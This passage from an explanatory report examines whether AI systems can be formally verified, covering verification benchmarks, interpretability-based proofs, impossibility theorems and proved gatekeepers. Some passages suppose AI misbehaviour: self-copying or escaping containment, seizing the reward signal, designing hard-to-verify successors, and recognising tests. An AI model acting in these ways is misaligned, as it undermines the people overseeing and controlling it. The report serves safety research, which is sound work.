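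The meaning of a sentence is also hard to specify formally. One set of verification problems included a network of about 4,000 parameters that detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The specification covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and its computer-generated paraphrases. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems in the set, which also included medical questions, but it found counterexamples for 647 of them. A proof would cover only the small network, not the language model. The box is also a rough substitute for every sentence with the same meaning, since it can miss other paraphrases and include points that correspond to no sentence.

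Verifiers can be wrong. The winning tool's developers proposed a set of problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof would probably indicate a bug. One tool claimed 12 such proofs and another claimed 18. Some counterexamples worked on one type of computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

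### Proofs based on an explanation

Bound propagation doesn't require anyone to understand how a network works, but an explanation of how it works might make some proofs much shorter, and so allow researchers to prove things about all inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then tried to prove a lower limit on their accuracy.

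The obvious proof runs the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 17 million lists, and each additional place multiplies that by 64. But suppose the network works by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output. The proof can then check how much more weight the network gives to larger numbers, and how reliably it copies each number, without running every list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such a proof also tests the explanation, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit for the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since used the same method.

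The main obstacle was small deviations between the network's actual weights and the explanation, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof must cover the case where they all shift the output in the same direction and add up to 1. As more layers combine more errors, this worst-case limit can become too loose to be useful, even if the explanation is nearly right. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

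### Heuristic arguments and the 432-parameter network

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to the ARC puzzles, works on estimates of this kind, which it has called heuristic arguments and now usually calls mechanistic estimates. A heuristic argument is based on the network's weights instead of test results, as a proof is, but it can assume that unexplained parts behave like random noise until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Under that assumption, the sum of the 100 errors would be about 0.1. If the errors turned out to be related, this estimate could be badly wrong, but the limit of 1 would still hold.

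Estimates could still be valuable for very rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a billion runs, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. With a good enough heuristic argument, researchers might calculate the risk from the weights without first observing a failure. The Center conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network, there is always a way to estimate its behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

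Its 2026 collection of test cases shows how far researchers are from achieving this. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest example that the researchers discuss has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. Its decision depends on whether a weighted difference between the two numbers is positive, and the weights differ between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the numbers are almost identical. The researchers calculated an error rate of

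$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to match the precision.

The Center judges whether this explanation is complete by counting the bits of unexplained coincidence it relies on. A weight having the required sign counts as one bit, because a random weight would have that sign half the time. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons for another 4, and the two near-equalities for 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

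The Center's researchers also more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and gives the right answer for 95.3% of lists of ten numbers. They worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one approximately stores the largest positive number seen up to the previous step, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Most of the other 11 have denser connections that fit no such description, and checking every region separately isn't feasible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone could estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it.

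The researchers also designed a network by hand for the same task. For each number, it uses 22 neurons to calculate the largest of the others, and it is right 99% of the time. By the formula for this type of network, it has 726 parameters, so people can understand a larger network than the trained one they failed to understand. The trained network is hard to understand mainly because its structure is irregular. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a language model, though few people have worked on these test cases, and the Center published them partly to attract more.

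### Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

If irregular structure is the problem, developers could try to train networks with less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else intact severely damaged the model's performance, which is good evidence that the model used it.

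*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from circuits to single weights, and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. A circuit that explains one task therefore doesn't show what its weights do in other tasks. A proof about every input would need to cover all of these roles and the weights that remain unexplained.

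At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, argues for choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on a version of Claude that could recognise when it was being tested, where pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction was more effective than more complicated methods. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had already said that partial understanding is useful when combined with other safeguards. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for robust guarantees.

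*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach rewards whatever improves a measurement, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. Interpretability methods also have to compete with simpler methods that ignore the model's internals, so research that would take longer to produce results may not continue. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that the uses of the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have planned theirs around applications ten years away. The Alignment Research Center argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated networks before attempting enormous ones.

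Neither side claims that anyone can fully explain a large model today. They disagree mainly about where to put their effort. Understanding most of a model's concepts most of the time could be very useful for monitoring it or noticing signs of deception. It is much less useful for a proof, which has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do. Nanda's pessimism about guarantees fits the results so far, but a few years of work by a small field can't show that complete explanation is impossible.

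### Size, structure or specification?

| System | Size | What people have proved | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 7,500 lines of C, later about 10,000 | The code does exactly what its specification describes | 2009 |
| Philipp's security software | 77,700 lines, written by AI | No run-time errors; full correctness for selected parts | 2026 |
| Transformers that find the largest number | One layer | A lower limit on accuracy over all inputs | 2024 |
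| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters in each network | Rules about whole classes of situation, with 139 proofs and 47 violations | 2025 |
| Cersyve controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Safety in every permitted state, for six of 12 problems | 2025 |
| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 parameters | Small changes to one image don't alter its class, in 125 of 200 problems | 2025 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | The same kind of property, in 17 of 18 problems | 2025 |
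| AlgZoo network for lists of ten | 432 parameters | No full explanation or competitive estimate of its accuracy | 2026 |

For properties that concern all of a trained network's inputs, irregular structure is the binding limit today. Neither size nor a missing specification explains the failure on the 432-parameter network, because the network is tiny and its task has an exact specification. Size is clearly also a limit for today's largest models, which have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16, but researchers meet the limit of irregular structure first.

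As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification is becoming the main limit on verifying conventional code. It would also be the next obstacle to verifying a generally intelligent network, even if people could follow the network's structure. To prove that such a system will never copy itself to another computer, someone would have to define copying exactly, including copies that the system encrypts, sends in pieces or persuades a person to make.

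## Does generality make verification impossible in principle?

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever copy itself, even if copying is defined exactly. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Several recent papers use Rice's theorem, or related results, to argue that nobody can verify a generally intelligent system. The theorems are sound, but most of the papers' conclusions go well beyond them.

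### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is under 100 lines long, which an algorithm can easily check.

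The proof relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will copy itself to another computer. To find out whether a program $P$ stops on the input $w$, someone could write a new program that runs $P$ on $w$ in a sealed simulation, where $P$ can't affect anything outside, and that copies itself to another computer if the simulation finishes. The new program copies itself exactly when $P$ stops on $w$. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for any $P$ and $w$, so no such checker can exist.

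The same method works for other behaviour. Let $q$ be a program that has the property in question, and suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks it. The new program $Q$ is

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} q(y) & \text{if } P \text{ stops on } w \\ \text{no output, ever} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and it has the property exactly when $P$ stops. If a program that runs forever does have the property, as with "never copies itself", the proof uses a $q$ that lacks it.

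### One program or every program

Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of about ten lines could test the even numbers in turn and copy itself if it found a counterexample. Nobody knows whether this program is safe, because it is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. But if we delete the instruction to copy, the program is obviously safe, even though nobody knows whether it will ever stop.

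Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and engineers have proved the seL4 kernel correct. But in any given formal system, some safe programs can't be proved safe. Otherwise one could check any program by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until it either copied itself or a proof showed that it never would. Rice's theorem rules out such a checker. A designer who needs a proof has to avoid these unprovable programs, as with the first version of the Goldbach program.

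### Containment and machines that halt

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) is the best-known application to AI. It assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can run, with input potentially as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a system to see whether it does harm. No single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, according to the Max Planck Society's summary of the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof has the same form as the one about copying, with harm in place of copying.

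This is correct for AIs in general, but it doesn't establish that any particular AI is uncontainable. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet people still prove things about the programs they choose to run on it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the result doesn't preclude practical work on the foundations of AI safety. The assumption does fit an agent that runs any code its users supply and gives that code full access to the outside world. No one can guarantee the behaviour of such an agent without restricting the code or its access.

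*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It proposes building AIs from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, so that alignment comes from the architecture. It also proposes requiring the AI always to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

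The first proposal matters most, because a guarantee of halting isn't enough. For example, a program could take a number $n$ and run $P$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, then copy itself if $P$ has stopped and print 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it is safe for every $n$ only if $P$ never stops on $w$, so checking that it is safe would require solving the halting problem. If the length of the input is also limited, one could in principle try every input, but even for inputs of 1,000 bits that would take far too long.

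Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to physical computers, because their memory is finite. If nothing outside interferes and it doesn't act at random, such a machine must eventually repeat itself, so following it for long enough would answer every question about its behaviour. This is little practical help, because a machine with just one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, which is far beyond Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe can have performed.

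A proof rarely has to go through every state. Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ positions, and nobody has worked out perfect play, but it is easy to prove that a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. Every diagonal step ends on a square of the same colour, so the claim holds after any number of moves. Proofs about programs often work the same way, by finding a fact that each step preserves.

### Systems that modify themselves

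Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers the halting-machine answer inadequate. The paper accepts that someone could check a single finite system at a fixed moment, though perhaps not in a feasible time. But it argues that a general system will modify itself, so the guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot's proof again uses the halting problem. A program run that stops can be recorded in a finite table of times and memory cells, so an algorithm that could tell which statements hold in all such tables could also tell which programs stop.

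Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a method that handles every case. A particular statement about infinitely many finite systems can still have a short proof. The proof about the bishop, for example, works on chequered boards of every size.

The paper's main new theorem concerns a modification rule $\Phi$, which takes a program $x$ and produces its next version $\Phi(x)$. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide membership of the set

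$$\{\,x : x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\,\}$$

which contains the programs whose safety status stays the same after one modification. It makes three main assumptions:

- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the present version, not on its code.

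Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

That proof is valid, but Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. This doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule removes the output for every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts this is always right. (This counterexample is original, and readers should check it.)

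Some self-modification rules do make it undecidable whether a safe system's new version will also be safe. Suppose the new version searches for a question to which the old version would answer "yes", and copies itself if it finds one. No algorithm can decide, for every safe old version, whether the new one will be safe. But designers could instead have the system adopt a new version only if a reliable checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. That rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the second assumption fails. The third assumption is also a poor description of a system that edits its own code, since two programs can behave identically but respond differently to the same edit.

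Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AGI can't solve the problem by supervising another AGI, because an adequate supervisor would be just as hard to verify. A related theorem states that any verifier that inspects finitely many inputs will approve some system that behaves badly on every other input. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to verifiers that read the code, because they can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the bound on the two-neuron network did. A supervisor that checks proofs also doesn't have to be as capable as the system that finds them, and it can be a proof assistant rather than an AGI.

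### Can anyone certify that a system is general?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to generality. It defines an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. An AGI must meet nine requirements, including succeeding on most of the tasks, learning new ones quickly, using tools well and rarely breaking its constraints. Rice's theorem applies because whether an agent meets these requirements depends only on its behaviour, and some agents meet them while others don't. Majumdar concludes that no algorithm can correctly decide which agents are AGIs, and that plans for self-improvement that rely on an agent certifying its own generality are therefore ill-posed. Alfonseca and co-authors made a similar claim earlier about recognising superintelligence.

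Majumdar's argument from Rice's theorem doesn't work as stated. Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and an agent may take up to a million steps on each. A certifier can run the agent on every task and calculate its score. If chance is involved and each random choice has finitely many outcomes, there are still only finitely many possible runs, so the certifier can check them all. This might take far too long, but it is an algorithm of the kind that Majumdar claims cannot exist.

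With infinitely many tasks, undecidability can return, but in a weak form. The probabilities of the tasks add up to 1, so some finite set of tasks accounts for at least 99.9% of the total. If each task has a finite time limit, running the agent on that set gives its overall success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Doubt remains only for agents within that margin of the pass mark, and a larger set of tasks narrows the margin. This argument is original and needs checking. It applies both to the requirement to succeed on most tasks and to Majumdar's safety requirement, which limits how often the agent breaks its constraints.

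### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

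Let $A$ be an accurate system that always gives some answer. The proof constructs a program that runs $A$ on the question of whether the program itself will stop. If $A$ outputs "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. $A$ can't output "yes", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can prove that the program stops, but $A$ can never give that answer. Retraining $A$ to recognise the program doesn't help, because the same construction produces a new program for the retrained system.

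A version with a time limit applies to finite computers too. For any number of steps $T$, there is a program that won't stop within $T$ steps. People who trust $A$ can easily prove this, but $A$ must output "don't know" unless it spends nearly $T$ steps on the question. In a version about safety, $A$ can't certify that a certain harmless program never enters a harmful state.

The proof is sound, but the same argument applies to humans. Suppose the program gives Alice two buttons, "yes" and "don't know", to answer whether it will stop. It runs forever if she presses "yes" and stops if she presses "don't know". If Alice never says anything false, she can't press "yes". Bob, who trusts her, can correctly announce that the program will stop. A second AI that trusted $A$ could do the same for $A$'s program. The difficulty is in answering a question when one's own answer changes the truth.

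Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can have insights that no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior. A central objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

The theorem also does little to rule out verification. It assumes a system is accurate and trusted, perhaps because someone has proved it accurate, and shows that such a system must sometimes abstain. It does limit systems that try to verify themselves. If $A$ accepted a proof of its own accuracy and then reasoned as its users do, it would answer "yes" and be wrong. An accurate system must therefore either reject such a proof or fail to conclude "yes" from it.

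### When checking is possible but hard

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) starts from a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and imagines an AI system that takes their values as its $m$-bit input. The system acts safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely otherwise. It is therefore safe for every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for all $2^m$ settings of its variables. Yao concludes that verifying such systems is at least as hard as recognising tautologies.

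Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a single setting of the variables that makes the formula false. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. The basic result is right, and researchers had published a similar one about neural networks by 2017.

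But the result is about the worst case, and other systems can be easy to verify. For example, the formula "$x_1$ is true or false, and $x_2$ is true or false", continued for 1,000 variables, has about $10^{301}$ settings, but a one-line argument shows that it is always true. Verifiers have also settled questions about some large networks, including VGG-16.

Yao defends focusing on the worst case by arguing that a highly capable AI will look for unusual situations in which its constraints fail. This is a good reason to require that a given system be safe on its worst input, but it doesn't show that the system will be among the hardest to verify. An AI that designed its own successor might deliberately make it hard to verify, but people could then refuse to run the successor.

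Yao also claims that verification remains hard when people tolerate a small rate of failure, but the proof covers only rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the input length in bits. For 100-bit inputs, that is less than one in $10^{30}$. Yao argues that high-stakes systems need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and that this rate falls within the hard region once a system is complex enough. In fact, it falls outside the region the proof covers once $m$ reaches 30, because $2^{-m}$ is then below one in a billion and keeps falling as $m$ grows. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are. The tests would have to resemble the situations the system meets in use, and Yao reasonably doubts that they would for a very capable AI.

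Yao also argues that safe networks take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. This conflicts with the proof's own premise that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. Under that premise, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under every small enough change to its weights, so the safe networks around it take up a positive volume.

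### Verifiers that reject some safe systems

Gumbau Mezquita describes the choice as a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Engineers usually give up completeness. For example, a verifier could reject every program that contains an instruction to use a network. It would never approve a program that copies itself over a network, but it would also reject every web browser. Many compilers similarly reject programs they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would run correctly.

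A less crude method is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety and a small checker verifies the proof. Whoever supplies the program does the harder work of finding the proof. An AI could use the same method by proving that each action is safe before taking it. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the AI could not then take safe actions whose proofs were too long for the checker. That could be a serious loss if the AI had to act quickly or deal with situations that are hard to describe exactly.

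Designers can also make the proof easier, as Melo and colleagues recommend. Yao's system, for example, becomes easy to verify if a filter replaces every unsafe output with a safe one. The system is then safe whatever the formula is, so a proof only has to cover the filter. This works if someone can specify the unsafe outputs, which is easy for a forbidden command but much harder for harmful advice.

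The main weakness of this reply is that the internal workings of today's most capable systems come from training rather than from a developer's design. Even a network with 432 parameters can be too irregular for people to explain. The impossibility theorems don't account for this difficulty or show that it is permanent.

### Would the same arguments apply to a word processor?

Many word processors can run macros, small programs stored inside documents. With enough memory, a macro can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every document, whether opening it will make it copy itself. In 1999 the Melissa virus spread through Microsoft Word documents, emailing itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. This conservative rule also blocks many harmless macros.

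Alfonseca and co-authors' argument therefore applies to a word processor as much as to a superintelligence. So does the claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Gumbau Mezquita identifies general intelligence with the ability to compute anything computable and to modify oneself without limit. A macro language has the first ability, and software that installs its own updates has some of the second. Yao's proof needs only a program that can evaluate a logical formula, which any spreadsheet can do. Majumdar discusses generality, but the appeal to Rice's theorem would be no stronger or weaker if the property in question were being a good spell-checker.

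Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem depends on generality because it requires a system to match people on every problem they can provably solve. So does Legg's theorem, which shows that nobody can prove a predictor is sufficiently general. Both theorems limit what a system can do or what people can prove about its competence, but neither rules out a proof that a generally intelligent system will never take some particular action.

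Conservative verification may still reduce the usefulness of a general system more than that of a narrow one. A word processor is nearly as useful without macros, but an agent forbidden to run new code or change its own methods without a proof might lose much of its generality, and no theorem establishes how much.

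## How does the chosen definition change what a safety argument must cover?

A proof that a generally intelligent system will never take a particular action must start from an exact description of what is being analysed. Depending on the definition of general intelligence, that may be an ideal agent, a learning rule or a trained system. None of the definitions is about safety, so a system could meet any of them and still be dangerous.

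### One robot under two definitions

Take a household robot with one safety rule: it must never light the gas hob unless an adult is in the kitchen. Suppose it counts as generally intelligent by Chollet's standard, because it learns new chores from a few demonstrations as efficiently as a person would. It may know nothing about kitchens when it leaves the factory. If $A$ is its learning rule and $h$ is everything it has experienced, the trained robot is $A(h)$, and the manufacturer has to show that

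$$A(h) \text{ obeys the rule for every } h \in H$$

where $H$ is the set of experiences that customers might give it.

Suppose instead that the robot meets the economic standard, meaning it can already do most paid work, including housekeeping, better than people. It then has most of its knowledge before it reaches a customer. If the manufacturer trained it on the experience $h_0$ and its weights never change again, the proof only has to cover the single system $A(h_0)$.

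The learning rule might be short enough to read, perhaps the 10,000 lines Chollet has in mind. The size of $H$ isn't necessarily a problem either, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases if some fact holds at every step. But the claim is probably false, because a robot that can learn any chore from a demonstration can also learn to light the hob in an empty kitchen if someone demonstrates that. The manufacturer would have to restrict what the robot can learn from, or block the action regardless of what the robot has learned, for example with a gas valve that stays shut unless a separate sensor detects an adult.

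The claim about $A(h_0)$ may well be true, but nobody can currently prove it, because it depends on how an enormous and irregular network responds to everything its cameras might show.

| | Judged by how efficiently it learns | Judged by the work it can do |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must describe exactly | The learning rule, and any limits on what it can learn from | The trained robot, including every weight |
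| What the proof must cover | Every robot the rule could produce, in every situation | This robot, in every situation |
| What the specification must define | Lighting the hob, and an adult's presence | The same |
| When someone must redo the proof | After a change to the learning rule or its limits | After a change to any weight |

A real robot could meet both definitions, and its manufacturer could then use the easier argument. But a robot that keeps learning in the customer's home needs the proof about the learning rule, whichever definition it meets.

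### What the other definitions leave to prove

The psychometric definition also requires the system itself to hold knowledge, so the argument must again cover learned weights. A tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score is for storing new long-term memories, so a system with full marks would keep changing after its makers had finished checking it. Their proof would have to cover both the trained system and everything it might later become.

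The theorems for the universal measure are mainly about AIXI, and a robot that can be built is at best an approximation of AIXI. A separate argument would have to show that the approximation keeps whatever property was proved for AIXI.

If an agent meets a standard that limits failure on every goal, its choices reveal a world model that an inspector can examine. The inspector could find out what the robot expects to happen when it opens the gas valve. This takes fewer tests than the definition suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof requires the agent to meet the standard only on $n$ suitably chosen goals, where $n$ is the maximum depth. Lu and colleagues add that success often depends on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website, so a safety inspector could concentrate on the steps that release gas.

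But the robot could have an accurate model of gas and still light the hob in an empty kitchen. If someone asks it to boil water, it achieves the goal when the water boils, whatever else happens on the way. The robot can also meet the standard without knowing about very rare events, and many accidents are rare. So the extracted model is useful evidence about what the robot knows, but the safety rule needs a separate proof.

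### Starting with unlimited computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought research should begin with ideal agents. In its 2014 technical agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that if nobody can describe how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands the problem yet. They took chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. Practical programs came later, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years after Shannon's paper.

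By this test, researchers were still confused about much of AI safety. AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, so a robot built on the same principle might take control of the signal instead of cooking dinner. Nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal in the outside world, even on an infinitely fast computer.

Self-improvement raised another problem. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system and wants to approve a successor that acts on what it proves in the same system. The agent needs to know that everything provable in the system is true, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove this about itself. In the simplest designs, an agent can therefore approve only successors that use weaker systems, so a robot that updated itself every month would use a weaker system each month. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016),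 is an algorithm that gives probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It is relevant here because, in a precise sense, it learns to rely on its own future probabilities. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

Research of this kind can also produce theorems about safety. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defined a pessimistic agent, which considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before, although the mentor might. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. A household robot built this way would be very unlikely to start the first fire in a house, even if nobody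 had told it what a fire was. Designers therefore don't have to list the dangers. But the guarantee assumes that the agent's set of hypotheses includes an accurate one, and the agent is as idealised as AIXI.

The most serious objection to starting with ideal agents is that their properties may not hold for approximations of them. A proof that a perfect chess player never loses a won position implies nothing about a program that looks ten moves ahead. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 actions that are all worth nothing, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The action it chooses will appear to be worth about 3.2, because it is the one with the largest overestimate. An ideal agent makes no such errors, so theorems about ideal agents needn't account for them.

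In 2020 MIRI reported too little progress on a separate, mostly unpublished line of research that it had begun in 2017. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a disaster. It stopped supporting its agent-foundations team later that year. These decisions reflect a judgement about how much time was left and don't show that the mathematics is wrong. However, the research had not produced a safety argument for any system that a company could deploy.

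### Guarantees for learning rules

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and revised in 2023, aims at theorems about agents that learn with limited resources. It is the closest match for a definition based on learning. The central quantity is regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same environment:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi'}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

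Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ the environment and $U$ a measure of how well things go for the user. A good learning rule has low regret in every environment in some large class, without prior information about which one it is in.

Traps make low regret impossible to guarantee without help. Suppose a robot faces two unlabelled valves, one for water and one that floods the house with gas. Any robot that has to learn which is which by trying them will do terribly in one of the two possible houses. In a 2019 paper, Kosoy let the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. She proved that the agent's regret is then low even in environments with traps. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and agents that consider finitely many hypotheses.

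Another part of the agenda, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the problem that the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could store. Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020. In their approach, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify only that every second symbol of a sequence is 0. The agent plans for the worst case that fits the hypothesis, so a theorem can hold without an exact model of the world.

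Kosoy's approach has an advantage over the study of AIXI because it accounts for the difficulty of learning, and parts of it also deal with limited computing time. The main problem is that its theorems apply to algorithms that researchers designed to satisfy them, and nobody has proved comparable guarantees for the large neural networks that companies build. Kosoy hopes that theory will catch up with practice, as it did in cryptography.

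Low regret is also weaker than a safety rule. If a robot can lose at most 0.1% of the achievable value over a million steps, a fire that ruins the last thousand steps is still within the limit. And if $U$ leaves out something the user cares about, a robot with no regret could still destroy it.

### A proved gatekeeper around an unproved system

Another strategy is to prove something about the capable system's effects without explaining the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In one version, a gatekeeper blocks every action that lacks an acceptable proof.

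A staircase shows how this could work for the household robot. A neural network chooses the robot's movements, and nobody understands it. A simple monitor hands control to a backup program whenever the robot comes within six steps of the edge. In the world model, each of the backup program's moves takes the robot one step further away with probability 0.9, but the robot slips one step closer with probability 0.1. Let $d$ be the distance in steps and define

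$$B(d) = 9^{-d}$$

After one move, the average value of $B$ is

$$0.9 \cdot 9^{-(d+1)} + 0.1 \cdot 9^{-(d-1)} = 9^{-d}$$

so on average $B$ never changes. At the edge itself, $B$ equals 1, and it is never negative. The chance of reaching the edge therefore can't be higher than the value of $B$ at the start, or the average would have risen. From six steps away the chance is at most $9^{-6}$, about one in 530,000 for each takeover, however the neural network behaves the rest of the time.

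A function like $B$ is a certificate. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, notes that writing a certificate by hand may be hopeless for complicated systems, but training a neural network to act as one may be feasible, since checking a certificate is much easier than finding it.

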